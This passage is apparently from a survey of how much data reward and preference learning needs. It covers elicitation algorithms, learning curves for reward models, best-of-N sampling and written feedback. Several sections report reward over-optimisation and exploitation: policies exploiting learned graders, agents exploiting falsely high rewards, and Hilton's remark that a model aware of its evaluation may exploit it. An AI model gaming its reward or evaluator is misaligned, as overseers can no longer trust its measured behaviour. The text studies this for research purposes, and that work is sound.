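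The customer who cares only about speed and quiet gives speed a share p of the total weight. If route A is a units faster and route B is b units quieter, she picks A when p is above b/(a + b). Suppose p is 0.7 and she never makes mistakes. The learner first sets a = b = 1, for a threshold of 0.5, and she picks A. It then tries a = 1 and b = 3, for a threshold of 0.75, and she picks B. With a = 3 and b = 5, the threshold is 0.625, and she picks A. After these three answers, p must be between 0.625 and 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, so after six it is 1/64 wide and its midpoint is within 0.01 of p.

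Pairs may instead arrive at random, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only the nearest threshold on each side of p matters, and the gap between those two averages about 2/n after n pairs. For a 95% chance that the gap is at most 0.02, the learner needs about 240 pairs. Narrowing the gap to 0.002 takes nine chosen questions or, for the same 95% chance, about 2,400 random pairs.

Ge and colleagues extend bisection to d features. Their algorithm narrows one direction at a time until the weights lie in a small cube whose centre is at most ε from every point inside it. Since the weights add up to 1, the cube has only d − 1 dimensions, and the number of questions is of order

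(d − 1)·log₂(√(d − 1)/(2ε)).

With ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, that is about 35 questions for ten features and 560 for a hundred. Random pairs offer no such guarantee, because in every pair one route may be better on all features.

The algorithm needs pairs whose features differ by specific amounts. Ge and colleagues allow for small inaccuracies by assuming that each answer removes two fifths of the remaining range instead of half, which adds about 36% to the number of questions. A route planner might find suitable pairs, but it is much harder to write two chatbot responses that differ by a specified amount in each of 2,048 features. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models.

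Noise removes much of the advantage, because a question that splits the remaining weights evenly is often close to a tie. Ge and colleagues' second algorithm therefore repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, it treats the weights as close to that question's hyperplane and moves on to the next direction. They prove that under the Bradley–Terry model the number of answers needed is polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

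The polynomial can still be large. With ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm has to detect margins as small as 0.033, at which the customer picks the better option only 50.8% of the time. The repetition formula in the proof gives about 380,000 answers per question, or 13 million in all. By the earlier calculation for pairs that differ by one unit in a single feature, a maximum-likelihood fit would reach a typical error of 0.1 with about 40,000 answers. The 13 million is higher partly because the proof is cautious, and partly because majority voting ignores how often each option won, which maximum likelihood uses.

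Other methods allow for mistakes without repeating every question many times. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes two of them, though its own method assumes error-free answers. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) choose questions that stay informative even if a limited number of past answers are inconsistent. Sauré and Vielma (2019) keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it after each answer.

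### Questions that change what the robot does

A question can reveal a lot about the weights without improving the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot must choose between two routes that use the same amount of energy. Route A is faster, which is worth 2 to the customer, and route B is two units quieter. Her weight on noise could be anywhere from −2 to 0 and her weight on energy anywhere from −10 to 0, with all values equally likely.

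Halving the range for energy shrinks it from 10 to 5, the largest reduction possible from a single question. But energy doesn't affect this choice, so a robot that takes route A has an expected regret of 0.5 both before and after the answer. Asking her to compare A with B shrinks the range for noise only from 2 to 1, but it reduces the regret to zero. The question about energy helps only if the robot later faces routes that differ in energy.

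Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by their effect on behaviour. Their robot estimates how much its current policy could plausibly lose from each state, and asks for a demonstration where the possible loss is greatest. In two simulated environments, this reduced the share of states that needed a demonstration by about 13% compared with picking states at random. They didn't compare it with choosing questions to narrow down the reward weights, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

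### Decisions made under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that when a learner can't ask questions and can only watch people make decisions, it learns more from hard cases than from clear ones. In their example, an official decides whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak of a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so the learner can't infer anything about the official's values from that decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against individual freedom.

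In their model, a person makes a yes-or-no decision knowing only the probability q that "yes" is correct. The best rule depends only on how harmful a wrong "yes" is relative to a wrong "no". Let c be the harm of a wrong "yes" divided by the sum of both harms. The person should then say yes whenever q is at least c. For example, if a doctor thinks that failing to treat a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating a patient who isn't having one, c is 0.1, and she treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 10%. If she treats a patient at 12% and sends another home at 8%, the learner can narrow c to between 0.08 and 0.12.

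Each patient therefore works like a random question about the doctor's threshold, and only patients near the threshold are informative. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 185 decisions. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it gives about 1,850. If every case is clear, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough. They also prove a lower bound that depends on p_c and ε in the same way, so no cleverer method could avoid the need for borderline cases.

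The same approach works for some people who decide badly. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If the learner is given this information, it can compute her probability from those two measurements, and the formula for the bound stays the same. If the learner isn't told which measurements she ignores, the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and Laidlaw and Russell need a further technical condition. When she relies on few measurements, this bound grows only logarithmically with the number available.

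They assume that the learner knows how likely each outcome is given what the person saw, which is rarely true. They also assume that people minimise expected loss, although behavioural economists have found that people often don't. A doctor who overestimates small risks would look like one who cares more about missed heart attacks.

### Asking which features matter

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not why. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also ask which feature was most responsible for each preference. When the delivery customer prefers the street to the riverside, time contributes 6 to the street's margin, energy 1, noise −1 and distance from people −3, so she would probably name time. With seven features, as in their experiments, the answer about features can provide up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for the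 comparison.

The simulations covered people with 20 sets of driving preferences, each answering up to 40 queries about pairs of car trajectories. The features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. Adding a question about features brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and lowered regret, whether or not the simulated people made mistakes. In a laboratory study, real users preferred the driving style learned with feature questions.

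In a pilot study with a few people, the feature question seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. The estimated coefficient that multiplies the margin in the choice model rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For a margin of 0.5, that would raise the share of correct answers from 69% to 94%. The researchers suggest that their algorithm may simply have picked easier pairs, which differed in very few features. They used both coefficients in the simulations with mistakes, so part of the improvement in those simulations, but not in the ones without mistakes, comes from more accurate comparisons.

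Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. For one set of true weights, it raised the probability that the learner assigned to nearly correct weights after 40 queries from 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the algorithm used predictions of who would say "I don't know" to choose its questions, this probability fell to 0.23, which surprised the researchers.

Basu and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of features. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu and co-authors let people teach the features first. For example, to teach a robot arm what "close to the laptop" means, someone moves the arm from right above the laptop to a position far away, and the robot learns that the feature's value decreases along the path. A path with 20 recorded positions contains 190 pairs in which the earlier position should have the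 higher value, so one movement supplies a lot of data about one feature. The robot then learns how to weight the features from demonstrations or corrections. In the paper's experiments, this took less data than learning features and weights together.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of feature-level feedback. People say which option they prefer on each feature and describe what mattered to them. The learner infers that any feature they don't mention was irrelevant to that comparison. It can then swap the values of unmentioned features between the two options and assume that the preference stays the same. If the person mentions two of six features, there are 15 such swaps, so one comparison becomes 16. The extra comparisons push the weights of the unmentioned features towards zero, much as an ℓ₁ penalty does, except that the person's description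 determines which weights to shrink.

The main task was to choose mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell, each with three possible values. The true reward depended on one, three or all six features. In simulations, the combined method needed fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

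Counting pairs understates the effort the method requires. A participant who answers one question about the whole mushroom and one about each feature gives seven answers per pair, so 30 pairs require 210 answers plus the descriptions. Peng and colleagues tested the effort involved with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who answered feature questions without giving descriptions took longer than those who made only ordinary comparisons. Those who answered feature questions and gave descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but with 12 people per group, a real increase could easily have gone undetected. The participants also worked from reward functions that the researchers gave them, and naming the features in a written rule is easier than working out why you like something.

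### Sharing features between people

More recent work learns the features from ordinary comparisons by many people, who don't have to explain their choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same d features, with different weights for each person. A neural network learns the features from everyone's pooled comparisons. The network stays fixed for a new person, so the learner only has to fit that person's d weights.

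How well the result carries over to new people depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. For a single model fixed in advance, with its loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Barreto and colleagues prove that the average loss on the data differs from the average loss in the whole population by at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

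A measures how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink A/n but leave B unchanged. With A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
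| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |

A thousand people who each answer one question give a better guarantee than a hundred people who each answer an unlimited number. When the learner chooses the best of many models, g also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models, which makes the bound larger but doesn't change this pattern. However, one answer per person isn't ideal for learning the shared features, because it gives almost no evidence of how that person's weights differ from anyone else's.

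To test the method, Barreto and colleagues created artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. These raters judged about 61,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public data set. The model had to learn its own features and then predict the choices of 500 new artificial raters. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new rater, it predicted about 70% of their choices correctly. Thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well to a new rater.

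Ten comparisons can't fully identify one of these users' preferences. There are 2¹³ possible combinations of likes and dislikes, so if all are equally common, it takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers to single one out. The features also have to be learned from data that distinguish between raters. When a network was trained without this distinction and only its last layer was refitted for each new user, it did no better than a model with no personalisation. The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance, though both are now old.

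The figure of 30 comparisons may not apply to real people, because the artificial users never made mistakes. Estimating margins to within about 0.1 for 32 weights takes around 3,500 comparisons at the earlier rate for noisy answers, with a constant of 1 and δ = 0.05. Predicting choices is easier than estimating margins, but the gap is still large. A second set of tests used existing reward models as the raters, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases after 50 comparisons. These tests excluded pairs on which no more than two raters disagreed with the majority, which favours any method that adapts to individuals. If everyone wants the same thing, a single shared reward is simpler and generally needs less data.

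### Picking the best of several responses

A company that trains a language model can also choose which responses people compare. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the company pairs it with one of the others, either a random one or the worst. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* examines how to choose N.

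A larger N widens the margins that the reward model learns but worsens connectivity. In the simplest version, where the rejected response is an independent random one, the learned margin between a response better than 90% of what the model writes and one better than 45% is (N − 1)·ln 2. The better response wins 67% of the comparisons between them at N = 2 and 99% at N = 8, so the learner can find their order from fewer examples when N is larger. But these margins depend on N, so they don't measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other.

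The drawback of a large N is that poor responses rarely win. Both responses come from the worse half of the model's output in 12.5% of pairs at N = 2 but only 0.2% at N = 8, so the learner gets almost no data on how to rank mediocre responses against bad ones.

In simulations, a larger N was accordingly better with few pairs and worse with many. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate as the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. The researchers then generated responses to real prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used an existing reward model as the judge. A larger N again helped when pairs were scarce, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Unlike in the simulations, the smaller N never became more accurate than the larger one. The researchers suggest this may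 be because the test pairs depended less on connectivity.

The paper recommends a large N when human labels are the bottleneck. Whether this saves labour depends on how people find the best response. The paper's figure is log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. At N = 16, the 2,048 pairs would need about 30,700 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at N = 2, which need one each. The advice makes more sense for images, where someone may be able to spot the best of 16 at a glance.

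The company can also change which responses the model tends to write. The learned margin between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. Generating many responses that are mediocre but not dangerous therefore helps separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. On a safety data set, with N = 4, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, and generating more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

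### Stopping when the robot has seen enough

A company could also let the robot test whether it needs more data, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. Trinh and colleagues define demonstrations as sufficient when the robot is 95% confident that its regret is below a chosen threshold. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random, so a threshold of 0.1 means the robot achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

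The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it has to estimate its regret. It starts from a prior distribution over weights and updates it after each demonstration, assuming that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions. It then draws many reward functions from the updated distribution and computes its current policy's regret under each. With 1,000 draws sorted from lowest to highest regret, the 950th would estimate the level that regret stays below with 95% probability. To allow for sampling error, the robot uses roughly the 961st. If that value is below the threshold, it stops asking.

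In a grid of 25 cells with four features, five or six demonstrations brought this estimate close to zero. Trinh and colleagues calculated that, for a threshold of 0.1 in a common set of grid environments, the bound from Abbeel and Ng would require 1.6 million demonstrations and the bound from Syed and Schapire would require 3.7 million. These older bounds guarantee success without a prior and before anyone has seen the data. The new test can stop early when the demonstrations are informative, but its 95% confidence is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the demonstrator.

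Simpler stopping rules don't look at regret. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, but this can happen because the demonstrations all show the same thing. Another sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them, which uses up data that could have helped with learning. Eleven people tried all three rules in a grid environment and a driving environment, with a regret threshold of 0.3:

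| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid | States demonstrated, driving | User rating, grid | User rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret test | 22% | 25% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 69% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Policy matches held-out data | 64% | 60% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The differences between the ratings, which run from 1 to 5, weren't statistically significant, but the reduction in demonstrations was. People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulations used at the same threshold. The researchers think people picked informative states to demonstrate, while the simulations picked states at random.

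The test tolerated some bad demonstrations. In simulations, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time, until about 20% of them were suboptimal. A missing feature could be more dangerous, because Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features. A delivery robot without a feature for road crossings could become confident that its regret is low while taking a route with five crossings.

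## What measured learning curves show for neural reward models

The stopping test needs a list of features and a prior over their weights. A developer who trains a whole neural network has neither, and the bounds for networks don't give a usable sample size, so developers measure how accuracy changes as they add data. Suppose a company has 68,000 comparisons. It sets 4,000 aside and trains four reward models on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 of the rest. Then it counts how often each model agrees with the raters on the 4,000 pairs. A plot of this accuracy against the size of the training set is called a learning curve. If each doubling has added about one percentage point, the company can guess that the next will add about one more.

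The curve has to flatten at some point, because people disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 77% of pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, each rater picks the more popular option 87% of the time, and no reward model can predict a rater's choices more accurately than that. If instead raters always agree on 54% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 77%. A reward model at 75% accuracy may therefore be 12 points below its limit or only 2.

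A learning curve also describes the reward model's performance only on comparisons like the 4,000 that the company set aside. If all the data are about cooking, the curve can't show how well the model will do on medical questions. Training a policy creates the same problem, because the policy may produce responses that are rare or absent in the data, as in the playground example.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2023

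With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. They also tried 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated answers, and with 1,400 the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. The true rewards in these tasks are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, so it isn't surprising that a few hundred answers were nearly enough.

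Atari games, where the reward model's only input is the screen, were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, but it never reached that level on Breakout or Space Invaders. The researchers also collected 5,500 human answers per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Teaching a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

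An agent's score is a noisy measure of how much a reward model has learned, because it also depends on how well the agent happens to learn. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the score on Breakout from 40 to 100 but lowered it on Q*bert from 7,800 to 5,800. The extra labels probably didn't make the Q*bert reward model worse. Human raters in that study gave the wrong answer 5–10% of the time. In simulations, similar error rates did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

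Held-out accuracy is steadier. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points and the trend continues, gaining five more points would take either about 23 times as much data (1.5 million comparisons) or a model seven times as large. But the trend can't continue for long, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

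*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits a curve to data on how helpful a chatbot's answers are:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point, close to Stiennon and colleagues' figure. At 80,000 comparisons and 72% accuracy, that removes about one error in 27. The formula for customers who never make mistakes would have halved the errors, but many of these "errors" are probably just disagreements between people.

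The two studies differ on whether more data or a larger model helps more. In the 2022 formula, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model, whatever the base of the logarithm, while Stiennon and colleagues found that the larger model helped more. The 2022 paper also reports curves for reward models trained on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. These curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The paper concludes that simple predictions are difficult, so a curve fitted to one data set is a poor guide to results on another.

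### How data size affects over-optimisation

Human labels are too expensive for experiments that need very many of them, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons.

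With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data. Larger models generally improved faster, but they didn't need noticeably less data to start improving. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the small data sets lacked information that longer training couldn't supply. The researchers warn that the larger models' late start may be peculiar to their set-up. The threshold isn't universal, since Christiano and colleagues' robots learned from a few hundred answers. The gold model's answers are also always consistent, so real people might have to supply more comparisons.

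Gao and colleagues then optimised policies against the learned rewards. The gold score rose at first and later fell, which they call over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling with the reward model as the judge, the gold score follows

x·(α − βx),

where x is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at x = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at x = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. By x = 4 the whole gain is gone. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the value of x at which it occurs.

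More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although α and β changed less smoothly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. A company can measure held-out loss and would like to use it to predict how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger network, but they found only weak evidence for this.

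Over-optimisation happens with human raters too. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Their final reward model was also biased towards long summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model gave the improved version a higher score 63% of the time, while human judges chose it 76% of the time.

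Collecting fresh comparisons during training reduces the problem. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons collected only at the start gave poor results, because the agent soon behaved in ways that the early clips didn't cover. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βx·log k if α and β are the same in every round.

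### Retraining from scratch on a learned reward

An agent that learns alongside its reward model can do well even if the finished reward function is bad. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new agent from scratch. If the learned reward were equivalent to the true one, the new agent should do about as well as the original, but it often did much worse.

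One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Simulated raters compared clips of an agent that practiced for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, and the number of comparisons was always the same. As practice increased, this original agent got better, but new agents trained on the learned reward did worse. The researchers ran reward learning ten times for each amount of practice and trained five new agents on each result, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the pattern.

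They think the cause is the choice of clips. An agent that practices a lot soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running, and few show the transition from stumbling to running. The reward model then learns to tell good running from slightly better running. A new agent starts by flailing, and the reward model provides little useful guidance at that stage. The original agent had got past this stage under earlier versions of the reward.

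In another experiment, an agent in a small grid earned reward for staying in an inner room. It rarely went outside, so the data barely constrained the learned reward there, and the reward network sometimes gave an outside location the highest reward. Some new agents trained on this learned reward earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the falsely high rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original, although averaging had barely affected the original agent. More practice had no significant effect in this kind of environment, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize. The tasks were also very simple, and the researchers don't know whether the same remedies would work at a larger scale.

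A company that needs only one agent in one environment can keep the agent and discard the reward function. McKinney and colleagues argue that in this case the company has learned a policy, and the reward function was only a training aid. If the company wants to reuse the reward function with a better algorithm or a different robot, it has to test it by retraining, because the original agent's performance and the reward function's accuracy on that agent's clips are not enough evidence that it will work.

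### What millions of comparisons add

Online forums supply far more preferences than paid raters can. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tested them on other kinds of data. The results depended on what the test measured:

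- On tests of whether a model notices planted errors or well-written answers that miss the point, the loss fell as a power law for every model size, meaning that each doubling of the data removed a constant percentage of it.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
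- On tests of which answer people or GPT-4 simply preferred, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, whatever the size of the model.

Style causes part of the difficulty with subjective preferences. Early in training, the reward model correctly judged 82% of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Further training mostly improved the second figure, so the model came to depend less on length. Some of the people and models that labelled the test data favour long answers, so a reward model that has stopped favouring them loses accuracy on those tests. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion-parameter one, but more data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open.

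The source of the comparisons can matter more than their number. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. With the same number of pairs, it scored 77% when they came from Reddit and 69% when they came from Quora. At one percentage point per doubling of the data, closing the seven-point gap between Reddit and StackExchange would take over a hundred times as much data.

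Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a similar limit in public preference data sets, many of which have labels written by language models. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their small, carefully chosen starting set didn't improve results. Adding checked pairs kept improving them, and about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

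Systematic labeling errors are a more likely reason the 12 million pairs were useless than random mistakes alone, because systematic errors don't average out. If 30% of the labels were wrong at random, each pair would still carry roughly 16% as much information as a correctly labeled one, so the 12 million would be as informative as about 2 million correctly labeled pairs. Liu and colleagues also improved their results by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the pairs they had discarded and adding those pairs back, which would be odd if the discarded labels had been random.

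People verified only a small set of pairs, and language models labelled many more with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. In one round of tests, language model labels made without such examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points over the starting set, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, and 3.2 when they had search engines, other tools and detailed guidelines. The final data set had 26 million checked pairs out of 40 million.

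These gains also depend on which test is used to measure them. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench weren't consistently better on other tests than those scoring around 80. A learning curve measured only on RewardBench would have shown progress that didn't consistently appear on other tests.

### Why pretraining may reduce the need for labels

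The sparse-reward experiments already suggested that comparisons mostly select and adjust features that a language model has learned from text. This can greatly reduce the data needed. Choosing the right feature from a thousand known ones takes about ten bits of information, while learning to recognise politeness from yes-or-no preferences alone could take a vast number of answers.

Wang and colleagues have some of the clearest evidence that comparisons change how a model weights features it already has. A model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83% on RewardBench, almost as high as one trained on the whole site, although much of the benchmark has nothing to do with mathematics. Votes about proofs are very unlikely to have taught the model what a safe or helpful reply looks like. More likely, they increased the weight on existing features such as correctness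 and clarity.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that tens of millions of comparisons don't make up for weaker features. After training on the same 26 million pairs, a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks and one based on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. The two networks are about the same size, so the gap probably comes largely from what they had learned beforehand. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 72.3.

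Training on cheap preferences can be a further stage of pretraining. Wang and colleagues took the 72-billion-parameter model, with and without the forum stage, and trained it further on three labelled data sets. The table gives its accuracy in percent, after a correction for style:

| Labelled pairs | Code, no forum stage | Code, with forum stage | Maths, no forum stage | Maths, with forum stage | Human preference, no forum stage | Human preference, with forum stage |
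|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| 800,000 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

Training on 7,000 labels after the forum stage gave better results on all three measures than training on 100,000 labels without it. The comparison is imperfect because the three data sets differ in quality and subject as well as size. The forum stage also lowered some scores, including several for safety, and its benefit was usually smaller when there were more labels. Still, the results suggest that, for a developer with few labels, votes that people have already cast for other reasons can replace many additional labels.

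Gao and colleagues' reward models all started from pretrained networks, and the larger ones presumably had better features, but models of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance. Even with good features, a model apparently still needs data to learn which of them matter.

### Written feedback

If the features exist, an expert could also name the ones that matter so the learner doesn't have to infer them from comparisons. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks without a checkable answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research. A stronger language model acted as the expert and gave each story or plan a written critique and a score.

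Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton call this rise the performance gap, and they measure methods that need less expert feedback by the share of the gap they recover. In these methods, a copy of the weaker model does most of the grading, and the expert's feedback is used to improve that grader. The expert gives new feedback on the policy's latest outputs when the policy starts to exploit the grader or after a fixed number of steps.

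One method puts the feedback in the grader's prompt, for example as a list of criteria based on ten graded examples. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap, compared with 8% without feedback in the prompt. Reaching 35% took about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of those judgments were used to choose between prompts and check for over-optimisation, rather than to write the criteria.

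For research plans, the same method recovered up to 35% with 30 times fewer judgments. But the grader had already recovered 39% with a plain prompt, so the expert's criteria added nothing. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

Training the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques worked better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer judgments than direct training, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. The critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. A grader trained only on scores began to misdirect the policy within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as much data as the largest critique-based run on stories.

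These savings may not carry over to human experts. The expert was a language model, which can write thousands of detailed critiques quickly, whereas a person who could make a comparison in a few seconds might need half an hour to review a research plan. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. In their tests, choosing the samples on which the grader was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, didn't help, so the gains from well-chosen questions in linear problems may not appear here.

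### How much alignment data will be necessary in the long run

Jacob Hilton, who worked on the over-optimisation experiments with Gao and Schulman, asks this in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* The answer affects how developers should organise data collection. They could scrutinise every example in a small dataset and perhaps consult the public about it, but a large one would require them to delegate, train raters, check the raters' work and guard against deliberate errors.

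Several of his considerations suggest that little data will be enough. Larger pretrained models learn a given task from fewer examples. Developers may need high-quality data only for the last few rounds of training. Models might also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people. In the extreme case, a model that already understands what "be intent aligned" means would need only enough data to recognise it as the goal.

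However, rewards carry very little information per trial, and RL from scratch can take tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master a simple video game. Even very large models should still need some minimum amount of information. Methods that rely on the model's own reasoning might fail or become unstable, and a model that knows how people evaluate it may exploit the evaluation. Developers may therefore prefer to supervise specific tasks directly, and as those tasks become harder and more specialised, describing the desired behaviour could take more information.

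The measurements support Hilton's point about the last few rounds, since 7,000 labels after a large, noisy forum stage worked better than 100,000 without one. There is less support for simply telling the model what to aim for. Ye and Benton tried a small-scale version of this with written criteria, which recovered at most about a third of the gap. Liu and colleagues' language models judged poorly until they had human-verified examples. Both results come from models well behind today's best, so they don't rule out the idea for stronger ones.

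In the comments on Hilton's post, one reader proposes aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback to keep alignment cheap. Hilton replies that RLHF already used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford to spend more than 1% of total training costs on alignment. For a hypothetical $1 billion project, 1% would buy 2 to 5 million comparisons at the handbook's price of $2–5 each. That is at least 30 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected, but at one percentage point per doubling, a thirtyfold increase would add only about five points.

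Another commenter objects that data don't determine how a model generalises, because many policies can fit the same data and only some are good. Hilton agrees that robustness matters but treats it as a separate question from whether the data favour the right behaviour. The two are hard to separate for learned rewards. In HalfCheetah, the labels were consistent with the true reward and the number of labels stayed the same, but whether a new agent could learn from them depended on which clips the raters had seen.
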